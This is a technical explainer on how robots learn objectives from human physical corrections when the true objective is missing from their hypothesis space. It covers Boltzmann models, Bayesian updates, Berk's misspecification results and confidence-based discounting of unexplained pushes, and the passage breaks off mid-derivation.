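# Learning from human corrections when the true objective is outside the learner's hypothesis space

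## How a machine learns an objective from people, and how its set of candidates can be wrong

Reward learning is a family of methods by which a machine infers what people want from what they do. The evidence may be a demonstration, a choice between two options, a rating, or a correction, which is any human act meant to change what the machine is doing. Engineers use these methods because few people can write down a complete objective in advance. The designer of a household robot, for example, cannot know which of an owner's possessions need special care. The best-known branch, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that a person is pursuing some objective and looks for the one that would make their behaviour sensible. Engineers also use reward learning to build reward models, the neural networks that score a chatbot's answers during training.

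All of these methods search a limited set of candidate objectives. If the person's real objective is not in the set, each piece of evidence still moves the machine towards some candidate, and enough evidence can leave it confident in an objective nobody wanted. Researchers have proposed four responses. The machine can learn from every correction anyway, give less weight to corrections that its candidates cannot explain, obey those corrections regardless, or ask the person what they meant.

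### The cup and the push

A robot arm carries a cup past a seated woman to a table. Its software measures the cup's height above the table but not its distance from her body. The cup comes too close, so she pushes the arm away, which also lowers the cup. The software registers only the drop, so it gives more weight to keeping the cup low and plans the rest of the path closer to the table but no farther from her. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) opens with this case.

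An objective is a rule that scores outcomes, either as a reward (more is better) or as a cost (less is better). A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as the cup's height, that an objective can weigh. The usual rule in this field multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

cost of a path = θ₁ × (feature 1, summed along the path) + θ₂ × (feature 2, summed along the path) + …

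The symbol θ stands for the list of weights. Once an engineer has picked the features, each setting of θ is a candidate objective, and the hypothesis space is the set of all these candidates. With height and speed as its features, the arm can represent "keep the cup low", "keep it high", "go slowly" and any mixture of them, but no setting of the weights represents "keep the cup away from her". A hypothesis space that lacks the person's real objective is misspecified.

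Weighted sums of this kind are still standard. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses one whose features may come from an engineer, a learning algorithm or a language model given a description of the task. The difficulty also extends beyond short lists that engineers write by hand. Bobu and colleagues (2018) argue that any model will fail to capture the motive behind some human acts.

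### Complying with a correction and learning from it

A push can have two separate effects on the arm. The arm complies when it gives way under her hand, and it learns when it changes the objective it uses afterwards.

Traditional controllers yield to a person's push but learn nothing from it. Under impedance control, the most common technique for arms that work near people, the arm behaves as though a spring tied it to its planned path, so it returns to that path after a push. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that the person therefore has to keep pushing until the task is over. It argued that people push on purpose, because the robot is doing something wrong, and that a push is therefore evidence about the right objective. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extended the argument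 to the off switch. Someone who shuts a robot down in a panic stops it for the moment and also reveals that whatever it was about to do deserved a very low reward.

A robot that learns from a correction also changes its behaviour in situations the person did not correct. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues observe in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) that if a person corrects an arm towards one table, a learning arm will also move closer to a second table that nobody has mentioned. This makes learning useful, but it also spreads the harm in the cup example. Complying with the person's push does her no harm, since the cup moves away from her while she pushes. The trouble starts when she lets go and the arm acts on a new weight for height. Unintended learning is a change in the learned objective that the person did not mean to cause. Losey and colleagues studied a milder form, in which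 the robot has all the right features but a clumsy push on a many-jointed arm disturbs several of them at once. The 2017 work by Bajcsy and colleagues assumed that the robot starts with the relevant features for each task.

### From a push to a set of weights

To learn from a push, the software needs a model of how a person's wants shape their acts. Most work uses the Boltzmann model, on which people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones:

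P(act | θ, β) = exp(−β × cost of the act under θ) ÷ [the sum of exp(−β × cost) over every act open to the person]

The cost of a push is the cost of the resulting path plus a penalty for the person's effort. The software estimates that path by bending the planned one smoothly in the direction of the push. The number β, here called confidence, sets how closely people's choices follow the objective. Suppose the person can push the cup up or down with equal effort, and a candidate θ gives the lower path a cost one unit lower. At β = 0 the choice is random, so each push has a 50% chance. The downward push has a 73% chance at β = 1 and a 95% chance at β = 3. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form partly on the grounds that it assumes the least about a person beyond their choosing, on average, an option close to the best.

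Papers differ on whether a larger β means a more rational or a more random person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) divides by β where the formula above multiplies by it, so a β near zero describes a perfectly rational person and a huge β a random one. Values of β are also comparable only once the size of θ is fixed, because doubling every weight in θ and halving β leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) fixes the size by considering only weight vectors with norm 1.

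Bayes' rule turns the model around, from the probability of an act given the weights to the probability of the weights given the act:

P(θ | act) ∝ P(act | θ, β) × P(θ)

The last term is the prior, the probability each candidate had before the push, and the result on the left is the posterior. The update shifts probability from candidates that made the push unlikely to those that made it likely. Some systems keep the whole distribution, but robot arms that must react within a fraction of a second usually keep only the most probable θ. The standard correction update is a fast approximation of this kind.

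### Three ways for the inference to go wrong

The Boltzmann formula makes assumptions about the cost function, how cost affects the person's choices, and which actions the person can take. Any of these assumptions can be false.

**The objective is missing.** This is the error in the cup example. Her push is a good way to move the cup away from her body but a poor way to lower it, because pressing straight down would have taken less effort. A correction is explained if some candidate in the hypothesis space makes it a sensible act, and no candidate does that for her push.

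**The learner's model of how people act can be wrong.** In a 2017 essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the end. Their simulated learner assumed that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After observing her relax for six days, it was very confident that she did not care about the paper. When she finally did the work, its estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because it could now explain her behavior only as erratic. A second learner, whose model allowed for people who overvalue the present, never became confident of the false conclusion. Both learners could represent how much Alice truly cared, so the first one's error came entirely from its model of how she acts. Wrong assumptions about what a person knows cause similar errors. Someone who walks to a café that has already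 closed may seem to enjoy walks, if the learner assumes they knew it was closed.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulations to compare learners that had the right model of a person's irrationality with learners that always assumed Boltzmann choice. They found that the wrong model hurt learning far more than the irrationality did. In one grid world, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because the better one lies beyond their planning horizon, and the Boltzmann learner concludes that the two rewards are worth about the same.

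Researchers disagree about how much a slightly wrong model of human behaviour matters. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they could construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but who leads the learner to a badly wrong reward. The construction is contrived, since it alters behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. They also proved that if the action probabilities vary smoothly with the reward weights, in a sense the paper defines, the expected squared error in the learned weights is at most a constant times the average error in the model. Their experiments, some with people playing a simple lunar-landing game, were consistent with this second result.

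Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They find that the Boltzmann model tolerates several kinds of error but has no guarantee against even a tiny error in the discount factor, which sets how much less a person values later rewards. The learned reward can then be almost unrelated to the true one. The two papers differ largely because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward, while the proof about the discount factor relies on many rewards fitting the same behaviour. A robot that has been pushed only a few times seldom has data that meet Hong and colleagues' assumption.

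A learner can be wrong about which options the person had. The denominator of the formula covers everything the person could have done, but nobody lists the corrections she could have made. If she can reach only the top of the robot's arm, she may only be able to push down. Software that assumes she could push in any direction will infer that she likes the cup held low. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the error with a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly wrapped bag of peanuts without noticing the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags infers that the shopper prefers bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

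In their simulations, set in small grid worlds with patches of lava, this error often made no difference to what the robot did. Most of the harm came when the best act was on the robot's list but unavailable to the person, and the person had other options that the list left out. The average loss in those cases was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list contained everything the person could do. In one example, the person had two poor routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes and plenty of lava, which is the reverse of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of options.

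### Noise, poor teaching and ambiguity

People's corrections are also imperfect, which the Boltzmann model accounts for with β. In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues show that noise affects the learner's estimates differently from a missing objective. Their software had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, and it estimated β along with θ. Given a flawless computer-generated demonstration of keeping a cup near the table, it put most of the probability on the right weights, at the highest β available. Given a real person's wobbly version, it still found the right weights, but with a lower β and more spread. The software had no feature for distance from the person's body, so when it was given a flawless demonstration of keeping the cup away from the body, it spread the probability almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β, as if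 the demonstrator had acted at random.

Poor teaching can mislead a robot even when it has the right features. Merker and colleagues describe a user who shows a robot how to carry coffee, steering carefully around the laptop but paying little attention to how close the mug comes to people. The robot has a feature for distance from people, but the demonstrations are bad evidence about its weight. Their method discards what the demonstrations implied about that weight, then asks the user to choose between paths that reflect different weights. In simulation, it beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when questions were few. The method only works if the robot already has a weight to re-estimate, and the cup robot has none for distance from her body.

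Some uncertainty remains however much good data the robot has, because two objectives can produce exactly the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate call this partial identifiability and distinguish it from errors in the behavioural model. It can cause serious problems when the robot moves to a new setting where the two objectives call for different behaviour. The true objective is still among the candidates that fit, so evidence from another setting may identify it, but no evidence can raise the probability of an objective outside the hypothesis space.

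### Why uncertainty over the candidates does not help

The robot could keep a probability for every candidate instead of committing to one. That guards against choosing too early, but it doesn't help when all the candidates are wrong, because their probabilities must still add up to one. Suppose there are two candidates, equally probable at the start, and they give her push probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. The posterior is 73% to 27%. If they had given it 0.0008 and 0.0003, so that the push was very unlikely under both, the posterior would be the same. Bayes' rule only compares candidates with one another, so the fact that they all fitted badly cancels out. Bobu and colleagues made this point in 2018 when they wrote that existing methods infer which hypothesis is correct but never whether any of them is.

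Statisticians have studied the long-run consequences since the 1960s. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a particular set of candidates even though none of them is true. The candidates in that set are the ones closest to the truth, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence:

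D(truth ‖ candidate) = sum over outcomes of [true probability × ln(true probability ÷ candidate's probability)]

The divergence is zero when the candidate predicts every outcome with the right frequency, and it grows as the predictions get worse. Several candidates may tie for closest, and Berk showed that the posterior need not converge on one of them. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which it does converge on a single point. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters and derived how fast the posterior concentrates near the closest candidate.

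The cup shows how strong the effect is. Suppose the software records only whether each push lowers the cup. She cares about distance from her body and not about height, but given how the arm moves, 60% of her pushes lower it. Candidate A, "keep the cup low", predicts lowering 80% of the time. Candidate B, a mild preference for high cups, predicts 30%. Both start with equal probability. After 100 pushes, 60 of which lowered the cup, the odds for A against B are

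(0.8 ÷ 0.3)⁶⁰ × (0.2 ÷ 0.7)⁴⁰ ≈ 6,200 to 1.

The divergence from the truth is 0.105 for A and 0.192 for B. The gap of 0.087 adds up over the pushes, and raising e to 100 times the unrounded gap gives the same 6,200. Another 100 pushes in the same proportion would raise the odds to about 39 million to 1. But A fits the data poorly. If A were true, the chance of 60 or fewer lowerings in 100 pushes would be about four in a million. The update does not reveal this poor fit because B fits even worse.

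Adding finer settings of the height weight would not correct the robot's mistake. A candidate with a slight preference for low cups would predict 60% exactly, the posterior would concentrate on that candidate, and the data would no longer show a misfit. She would still get a cup that is lower than before and just as close to her. To detect the mistake, the software would have to use other information, such as the sideways direction of her pushes.

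The example also shows that "closest" in these theorems means best at predicting what people do. A candidate can predict behavior well and still be badly wrong about what people want. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does dull work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that attributes the work to a love of dull tasks predicts correctly 99% of the time.

Kleijn and van der Vaart's theory assumes independent observations from one fixed source. A learning robot breaks that assumption because each push changes the weights, which change the path, which changes the next push. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners whose own actions shape what they observe, and note that their behaviour sometimes never settles. The odds above are therefore a simplified case, though this feedback gives no reason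 to expect the learner to find an objective missing from its candidates. Bervoets, Faure and Renou, working in Berk's setting, find that a learner whose candidates may all be false can sometimes gain by departing from Bayes' rule.

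## The case for learning from every correction

Pushing a robot arm takes effort, so someone who does it almost always wants to change what the arm is doing. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore treat a push as evidence about the objective.

Losey and colleagues explain that ignoring pushes as random disturbances amounts to assuming that every push is equally likely whatever the person wants. In the Boltzmann model this means β = 0, an extreme and usually false assumption about people. On this view, the robot should learn something from every correction, and engineers should deal with bad corrections by improving the learning rule.

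### Treating every act as a choice

Jeon and colleagues generalised the argument from pushes to nearly everything a person does around a robot. Their framework, reward-rational choice, treats an act as a Boltzmann choice from a set of options. To use it, an engineer has to specify the options and the robot behaviour each one stands for. Matching options to behaviour, which they call grounding, is necessary because an objective can score a path but not a shove or a sentence.

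| What the person does | Options the person had | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two paths | The two paths | The path itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Pushes the arm | Every shift in the arm's position | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or finishing the planned path |
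| Gives an instruction | Every instruction the robot can interpret | Any path that fits the words |

Once the engineer has filled in a row, the Boltzmann formula gives the probability of the act under each candidate objective. Doing nothing also counts as a choice, so a person who could have switched the robot off but let it carry on has given mild evidence in favour of its plan. Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback a person picks is also informative, since someone who hits the off switch has chosen not to make a small correction instead.

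If the acts are independent given the objective, their probabilities multiply. Discarding one act removes a factor from the product, so candidates that the act would have made unlikely remain under consideration. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that weighs efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a person, with 1,371 candidate weightings. A designer first supplied weights that worked in two training settings. Many candidates were consistent with the designer's choice there but produced quite different paths in two new settings. One improved path and one comparison then eliminated every candidate that produced a bad path in any of the four settings. If the robot had discarded either piece of feedback, it would have had more candidates left and less reason to prefer the right ones. The example depends, however, on the three features covering everything that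 mattered.

### Deriving the update

Bajcsy and colleagues derived a fast update for robot arms in terms of rewards. Bobu and colleagues later rewrote it in terms of costs, which is the form used here.

The software first works out which path the person seems to want:

corrected path = planned path + μA⁻¹U

U is the force of the push at the moment it happens and zero at every other moment. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the shift smoothly to neighbouring points on the path, and μ sets the size of the shift. The software then adds up each feature along the planned and corrected paths, giving two lists of totals, Φ_planned and Φ_corrected.

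Next comes the Boltzmann model, with β set to 1. The probability that the person wants the corrected path is

P(corrected path | θ) ∝ exp(−θ·Φ_corrected − λ × effort)

Here θ·Φ is the weighted sum of the feature totals, effort is the squared distance between the two paths, and λ sets how much people dislike exerting themselves. The Boltzmann formula's denominator takes too long to compute, so Bajcsy and colleagues approximate it from the planned path alone:

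P(corrected path | θ) ≈ exp(−θ·(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned) − λ × effort)

A candidate therefore gains probability to the extent that it makes the corrected path cheaper than the planned one. The last ingredient is a prior, a bell curve centred on the current weights θ with variance α. Multiplying the prior by the probability above and taking logarithms gives a score for any new set of weights θ′:

−θ′·(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned) − ‖θ′ − θ‖² ÷ 2α

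The effort term has gone because it does not contain θ′. Setting the slope of the score to zero gives the update:

θ′ = θ − α(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

The software raises the penalty on a feature when a push reduces that feature's total, and lowers it when a push increases the total. The learning rate α sets how far one push can move the weights. After each update, the software plans a new path, and the arm follows it while still yielding to the person's hand.

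Two steps in the derivation matter for corrections that the robot's hypothesis space cannot explain. The first drops the effort term, so an awkward sideways shove teaches the robot as much about height as a clean downward push that lowers the path by the same amount. The second holds β constant, so every push gets the same weight. If the derivation had kept β as a variable, the step would have been αβ(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned), and the robot could have taken a smaller step by lowering β for a push that seemed unreliable.

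The approximations seem to worsen performance only slightly when the features are right. In a simulated task with two candidates, Losey and colleagues compared the fast update with a slower method that keeps a probability for each candidate. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot's path is than the best one when scored by the person's true objective. Normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast update and 0.55 for the slower method.

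### What happened when people used it

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the update with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. Each worked with a seven-jointed robot arm under two controllers, one that learned from pushes and one that used impedance control and did not learn. In the three tasks, the arm tilted a cup, carried it too high above a table, or carried it over a laptop. The researchers chose the correct objective, showed participants the path they wanted, and asked them to get the robot to follow it with as little pushing as possible. Everyone tried each task twice with each controller.

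With the learning controller, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the robot's paths were closer to the desired ones. All three differences were large relative to the variation in the data (F(1,116) = 86.29 for force, 75.52 for time and 21.85 for path cost, each with p < 0.0001). On seven-point scales, participants rated the learning robot higher than the other for understanding what they wanted (5.10 against 1.70) and as a collaborator (4.80 against 1.80). They also found it much less work to correct, but not significantly easier to predict. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "fall into another mode".

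The results are strong evidence that learning from corrections is better than merely complying with them, at least when the robot's objective already includes the feature that needs correcting. In every task the objective had two features, speed and the one that needed correcting, so only one weight was unknown and the robot could interpret any push only as information about that weight. Participants practised on a version of the cup problem in which the arm came too close to their bodies, but in this version the researchers had given the robot the feature it needed.

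### The same update with the feature missing

Consider again the woman who pushes the cup away from her body, and suppose that height is the only feature whose weight the arm can change. The numbers here are illustrative. Along the planned path the cup's height adds up to 10, and her sideways push happens to bring the total down to 9. The weight on height starts at 0 and α is 0.5, so

new weight = 0 − 0.5 × (9 − 10) = 0.5

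The robot now penalizes height, so it carries the cup lower, but no farther from her. If she pushes the same way again and the total again falls by 1, the weight rises to 1, and a third such push raises it to 1.5.

If the software also has a second feature, the cup's distance from her body, and the same push raises that feature's total from 4 to 6, the weight on distance becomes 0 − 0.5 × (6 − 4) = −1. A negative weight favors greater distance, so the arm keeps away from her. The weight on height still rises to 0.5, which she did not intend, but she can fix that by lifting the cup a little.

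A person who dislikes what the robot has learned can push again, and the robot will learn from that push too. Being able to undo mistakes this way is a good reply to many complaints about the approach, but it fails when the robot's hypothesis space doesn't include distance. Lifting the cup returns the weight on height to 0 and leaves the cup too close, as it was at the start. Her next sideways push lowers the cup again. She can go on correcting the arm indefinitely without teaching it what she wants.

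### Learning only the feature that changed most

Researchers who favour learning from every correction have long known that pushing a robot has side effects. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of someone dragging a robot arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person might have intended any of these changes.

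In 2018 Bajcsy, Losey and two co-authors proposed that the robot should assume a person means to change one feature at a time. The robot compares the feature totals before and after the push and updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. The features must first be put on a common scale, because otherwise the robot could choose a feature just because its units produce larger numbers.

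In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a clumsy person tries to lower a cup but tends to pull it towards their body as well. This person had to correct the standard learner during an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the one-feature learner. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two learners behaved identically.

Their study with twelve people had more mixed results. When the cup's angle and height were both wrong, the one-feature rule learned weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, it disturbed the angle less but ended up with a worse height, probably because some pushes meant to lower the cup changed its angle more than its height, so the robot learned only about the angle. In both tasks the rule moved weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants felt they had less to undo, though they did not push for less time or with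 less force.

In the cup example with both features, the rule works as intended. Distance changed by 2 and height by 1, so only the weight on distance moves. Without the distance feature, height changed most, so its weight rises to 0.5 as before. The rule doesn't require people to intend every effect of a push, but it still requires the intended effect to be one of the robot's features.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

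The basic update produces one best guess, with no indication of how good it is. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) replaces the fixed learning rate with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The filter keeps a variance for each weight and takes smaller steps as that variance falls.

Losey and O'Malley describe a person who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop near a table. The basic learner learns to avoid both. With the filter, the robot can be confident about the laptop but unsure about the table. It can then start its next practice run near the table, where a correction would be informative. If nobody is available to correct it, it can choose a cautious path that would be acceptable under several plausible weightings. In simulations with 48 arrangements of laptop, table and starting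 position, the filter learned faster than the basic update, even though the simulated person's corrections were biased in a way that violated the filter's assumptions. They did not test the filter with people.

The filter does not solve the problem of a missing feature. In the cup example, suppose the variance of the weight on height starts at 1, the noise in her corrections also has variance 1, and each unit of weight lowers the planned total by one unit. If each of three sideways pushes again lowers the total by 1, the weight rises by 1/2, 1/3 and then 1/4. It reaches 1.08, a modest improvement on the basic update's 1.5. But the variance falls from 1 to 0.25, so the robot becomes much more confident in a preference she does not have.

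This false confidence comes from how the filter updates its variance. Losey and O'Malley note that the software can calculate the next variance before the person makes the correction, which is how it picks informative settings. A completely unexpected correction therefore reduces the uncertainty as much as one that fits perfectly.

### Stabilising the learning rule

A more recent method changes the update itself. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, start from the problem that someone who pushes too hard can make the weights swing back and forth without settling. They ask when a step brings the weights closer to the person's true weights θ*, and find that it does so whenever

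‖step‖² < 2 × step·(θ* − θ)

The update must move the weights towards their true values without overshooting by too much. Before the robot interacts with anyone, the designer supplies a prior over likely objectives and a model of how people push, including their errors. A neural network then learns an adjustment to the basic update that makes this condition hold for as many simulated pushes as possible. The adjustment can never be larger than the basic update, so that it doesn't outweigh the person's correction.

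Twelve people used the method to teach a robot arm three ways of carrying a cup past a plate and a pitcher. They spent less time correcting the arm than with the one-feature rule or with a rule that discounts corrections that fit none of the robot's hypotheses, and the arm's final paths had less regret. With both older rules, some participants gave up after a few corrections.

These results support the claim that discarding corrections hurts learning. Mehta and colleagues point out that a robot that learns only from nearly ideal pushes may learn nothing from a very clumsy person. But the robot's features covered all three tasks, so the study did not test the situation discounting was designed for. The method's advantage also depends on the designer's expectations, since it did no better than the other methods in simulations where the researchers trained it on the wrong prior.

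StROL still assumes that θ* exists somewhere in the space of weights. No weight on height expresses what the woman with the cup wants, so the steps have no right answer to approach. A designer could train the method on simulated people who push sideways and don't care about height, and it might then learn not to change that weight. But the designer would have to know in advance what the robot was missing.

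Other researchers have relaxed different assumptions. The basic update treats corrections as independent, but *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that people cannot fix everything at once. Someone who can hold only one of a robot's arms at a time may correct a bag's distance from an obstacle first and its angle later, so the sequence contains information that neither correction contains alone. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues built QuickLAP (2026), which uses a language model to interpret what people say while they push, and uses their words to help decide which features matter and how to interpret the push.

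### When learning from everything is right

The first condition is that the robot's features cover what the person cares about, or at least vary with it wherever the robot will use what it has learned. Suppose lowering the cup at one table also moves it away from the person. A robot that learns to keep the cup low will satisfy her there, but not if it uses the same weights at a table where low paths run past her knees. Bajcsy and colleagues left open how and when a robot should carry learned weights over to new tasks.

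The side effects of people's pushes also need to cancel out. In the previous section's version of the cup example, 60% of the person's pushes lowered the cup. If each push changes the total height by 1, up or down, the average change is −0.2. With α = 0.5, the weight on height then rises by about 0.1 per push, reaching 10 after a hundred pushes. If the pushes were evenly split, the weight wouldn't drift steadily, but with a fixed learning rate it would still wander by about 5 in either direction. A learning rate that shrinks over time reduces the wandering but only slows the drift.

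The software's model of when people intervene also has to be roughly right. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) tested the common assumption that people correct a robot only when its objective is clearly wrong. Sixty people supervised a robot that picked up objects and put them down, and they were more sensitive to poor behaviour when the robot was highly competent. A push from someone who has learned to expect good work may therefore signal a smaller error than the same push from someone who has not, but the basic update treats both pushes alike. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse objective than a designer would have written by hand.

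Finally, people must be able to see what the robot has learned and undo it easily. This was easy in the laboratory studies, because the arm changed its path within seconds and the participant was standing beside it. A supervised arm that does one job can meet all of these conditions if it uses a short list of features that its engineers have checked against what its users want. A household robot is much less likely to meet them, because its owners will eventually care about something missing from the list.

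## The case for discounting corrections the robot cannot explain

The standard update does not account for how much effort a push takes. Bobu and colleagues argued in 2018 that this effort is informative. The woman in the cup example pushes sideways, which is an inefficient way to lower a cup, so she probably wants something the robot has no feature for. The robot should therefore learn little or nothing from her push.

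Bobu and colleagues wrote on a poster about the work that when a person seems to act poorly under every hypothesis, "chances are we don't have the right hypothesis space".

### Treating confidence as a second unknown

The idea came from research on predicting how people walk. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) flew a small quadcopter through a room where a person was walking. Its software used a Boltzmann model in which people head straight for a known goal. If someone steps around a coffee spill that is missing from the model, a model with a fixed high β keeps predicting a straight line, and the quadcopter may fly too close.

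Fisac and colleagues therefore used β to measure how well the model currently predicts the person, rather than how rational the person is. Their software kept a probability for each of about ten values of β and updated these probabilities as the person moved. A detour made low values more probable, which spread out the predictions and made the quadcopter keep its distance.

Bobu and colleagues applied this idea to learning objectives. Their robot treats β as unknown, along with the weights θ, and updates both together:

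P(θ, β | push) ∝ P(push | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

The estimate of β is called situational confidence, meaning confidence that the robot's hypothesis space can explain what the person just did. If the robot is certain that β = 0, it learns nothing about θ from the push, because the likelihood of the push is the same for every θ. The likelihood therefore cancels out of Bayes' rule, and the posterior over θ equals the prior.

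A small example with made-up numbers shows the effect. Suppose the robot has two candidates, "keep the cup low" (a weight of 1 on height) and "keep it high" (a weight of −1). The woman can push down, which lowers the cup by 1, or up, which raises it by 1. She can also push sideways, which lowers it by 0.25 and takes extra effort that costs 0.25. The total costs are:

| Push | Cost under "keep it low" | Cost under "keep it high" |
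|---|---|---|
| Down | −1 | 1 |
| Sideways | 0 | 0.5 |
| Up | 1 | −1 |

At β = 3, the sideways push has a probability of 4.7% under "keep it low" and 1.1% under "keep it high". Both are small, but if the learner fixes β at 3, only their ratio affects its update. A starting probability of 50% for "keep it low" would rise to 81%.

Suppose the learner also considers β = 0, and the two values of β start out equally likely. At β = 0 the sideways push has a probability of 33%, much higher than under either candidate at β = 3. After the push, the learner puts 92% on β = 0 and only 53% on "keep it low". A push straight down would have raised the probability of "keep it low" to 79%.

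Repeated pushes widen the gap between the two learners. After ten sideways pushes, the learner with a fixed β has odds of about 2.2 million to one in favour of "keep it low". If one unknown β applies to all ten pushes, the other learner's probability for "keep it low" is back to almost exactly 50%, because the evidence has almost ruled out β = 3. Unlike a fixed β, an unknown β lets the learner consider that the push may have nothing to do with any of its candidates.

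Bobu and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector θ. Otherwise the learner could explain a poorly fitting push by shrinking every weight, and it would infer mild preferences instead of a low β.

The robot has time to do this calculation when the input is a complete demonstration. In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues used a grid of 19 weightings and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and approximated the Boltzmann denominator with 1,500 sample paths. Twelve people guided an arm across a table while keeping a cup away from a laptop, which was one of the software's features. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weighting. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, β came out low, as it had for the flawless version of that demonstration, and pooling all 12 moved even more of the probability to the lowest values. A later section covers some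 other demonstrations that produced misleading estimates.

### Measuring wasted effort

The joint calculation is too slow for an arm that has to respond while someone is pushing it. Bobu and colleagues made it faster by assuming that a person first decides what feature totals the path should have and then chooses a push that produces them. Pushes that produce the same totals have the same θ·Φ, so this term cancels out of the Boltzmann formula and only effort remains. The software can then judge how efficient a push was without knowing what the person wants.

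It computes the feature totals of the corrected path, as the standard update does, and then searches for u*, the easiest push that would have produced the same totals:

u* = the push with the smallest ‖u‖² such that Φ(path bent by u) = Φ_corrected

Here ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared torques that the push exerts on the arm's joints. In the cup example, u* is a push straight down, just hard enough to lower the cup as much as the woman's sideways push did.

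The probability of the actual push is then approximately

P(u | Φ_corrected, β) ≈ constant × β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The number k is how many torques make up a push, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints, and λ is the same penalty on effort as before. The factor β^(k/2) appears because Bobu and colleagues approximate the sum over all possible pushes with a bell curve centred on u*. Raising β increases this factor but shrinks the exponential, and the more effort the person wasted, the faster the exponential shrinks. Taking the logarithm and setting its slope to zero gives the β that makes the push most probable:

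β̂ = k ÷ (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

β̂ is the estimate of β. If k = 7, λ = 1 and ‖u*‖² = 1, a fairly direct downward push with ‖u‖² = 1.5 gives β̂ = 7 ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 7. A sideways push with ‖u‖² = 10 lowers the cup just as much but gives β̂ = 7 ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 0.39. A perfectly efficient push, with ‖u‖² = 1, would make β̂ infinite.

The formula uses the difference between the two squared efforts, not their ratio, so β̂ depends on the strength of a push as well as its direction. Suppose someone repeats the direct push twice as hard and the features change in proportion. Both squared efforts quadruple, to 6 and 4, and β̂ falls from 7 to 1.75. A forceful push can therefore seem harder to explain than a gentle one in the same direction.

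People also tend to disturb several features at once. Bobu and colleagues handle this by computing a separate β̂ for each feature, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of features.

### Shrinking the update

A β̂ of 0.39 is low compared with 7, but the formula does not say how low is too low. Bobu and colleagues settled this with labelled examples. They asked people to correct one particular aspect of the robot's motion, so they knew whether each push concerned a feature that the software had. They then fitted one curve to the β̂ values of explained pushes and another to those of unexplained pushes, using chi-squared distributions. Bayes' rule, with even odds at the start, turns a new β̂ into a probability:

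P(explained | β̂) = P(β̂ | explained) ÷ [P(β̂ | explained) + P(β̂ | unexplained)]

If a β̂ of 0.39 were nine times as common among unexplained pushes as among explained ones, her push would have a 10% chance of being explained. The value of λ doesn't matter at this step as long as it stays fixed, because doubling it halves every β̂, both in the labelled examples and in later use.

The new update is the standard one multiplied by a factor s between 0 and 1:

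θ′ = θ − α × s × (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

In the earlier example, the standard update raised the weight on height from 0 to 0.5 after one sideways push. If s = 0.1, the weight rises only to 0.05. At s = 1 the robot makes the full standard update, and at s = 0 it does not change its weights.

The factor s is not simply the probability that the push is explained. Write p for that probability and ΔΦ for Φ_corrected − Φ_planned. Then

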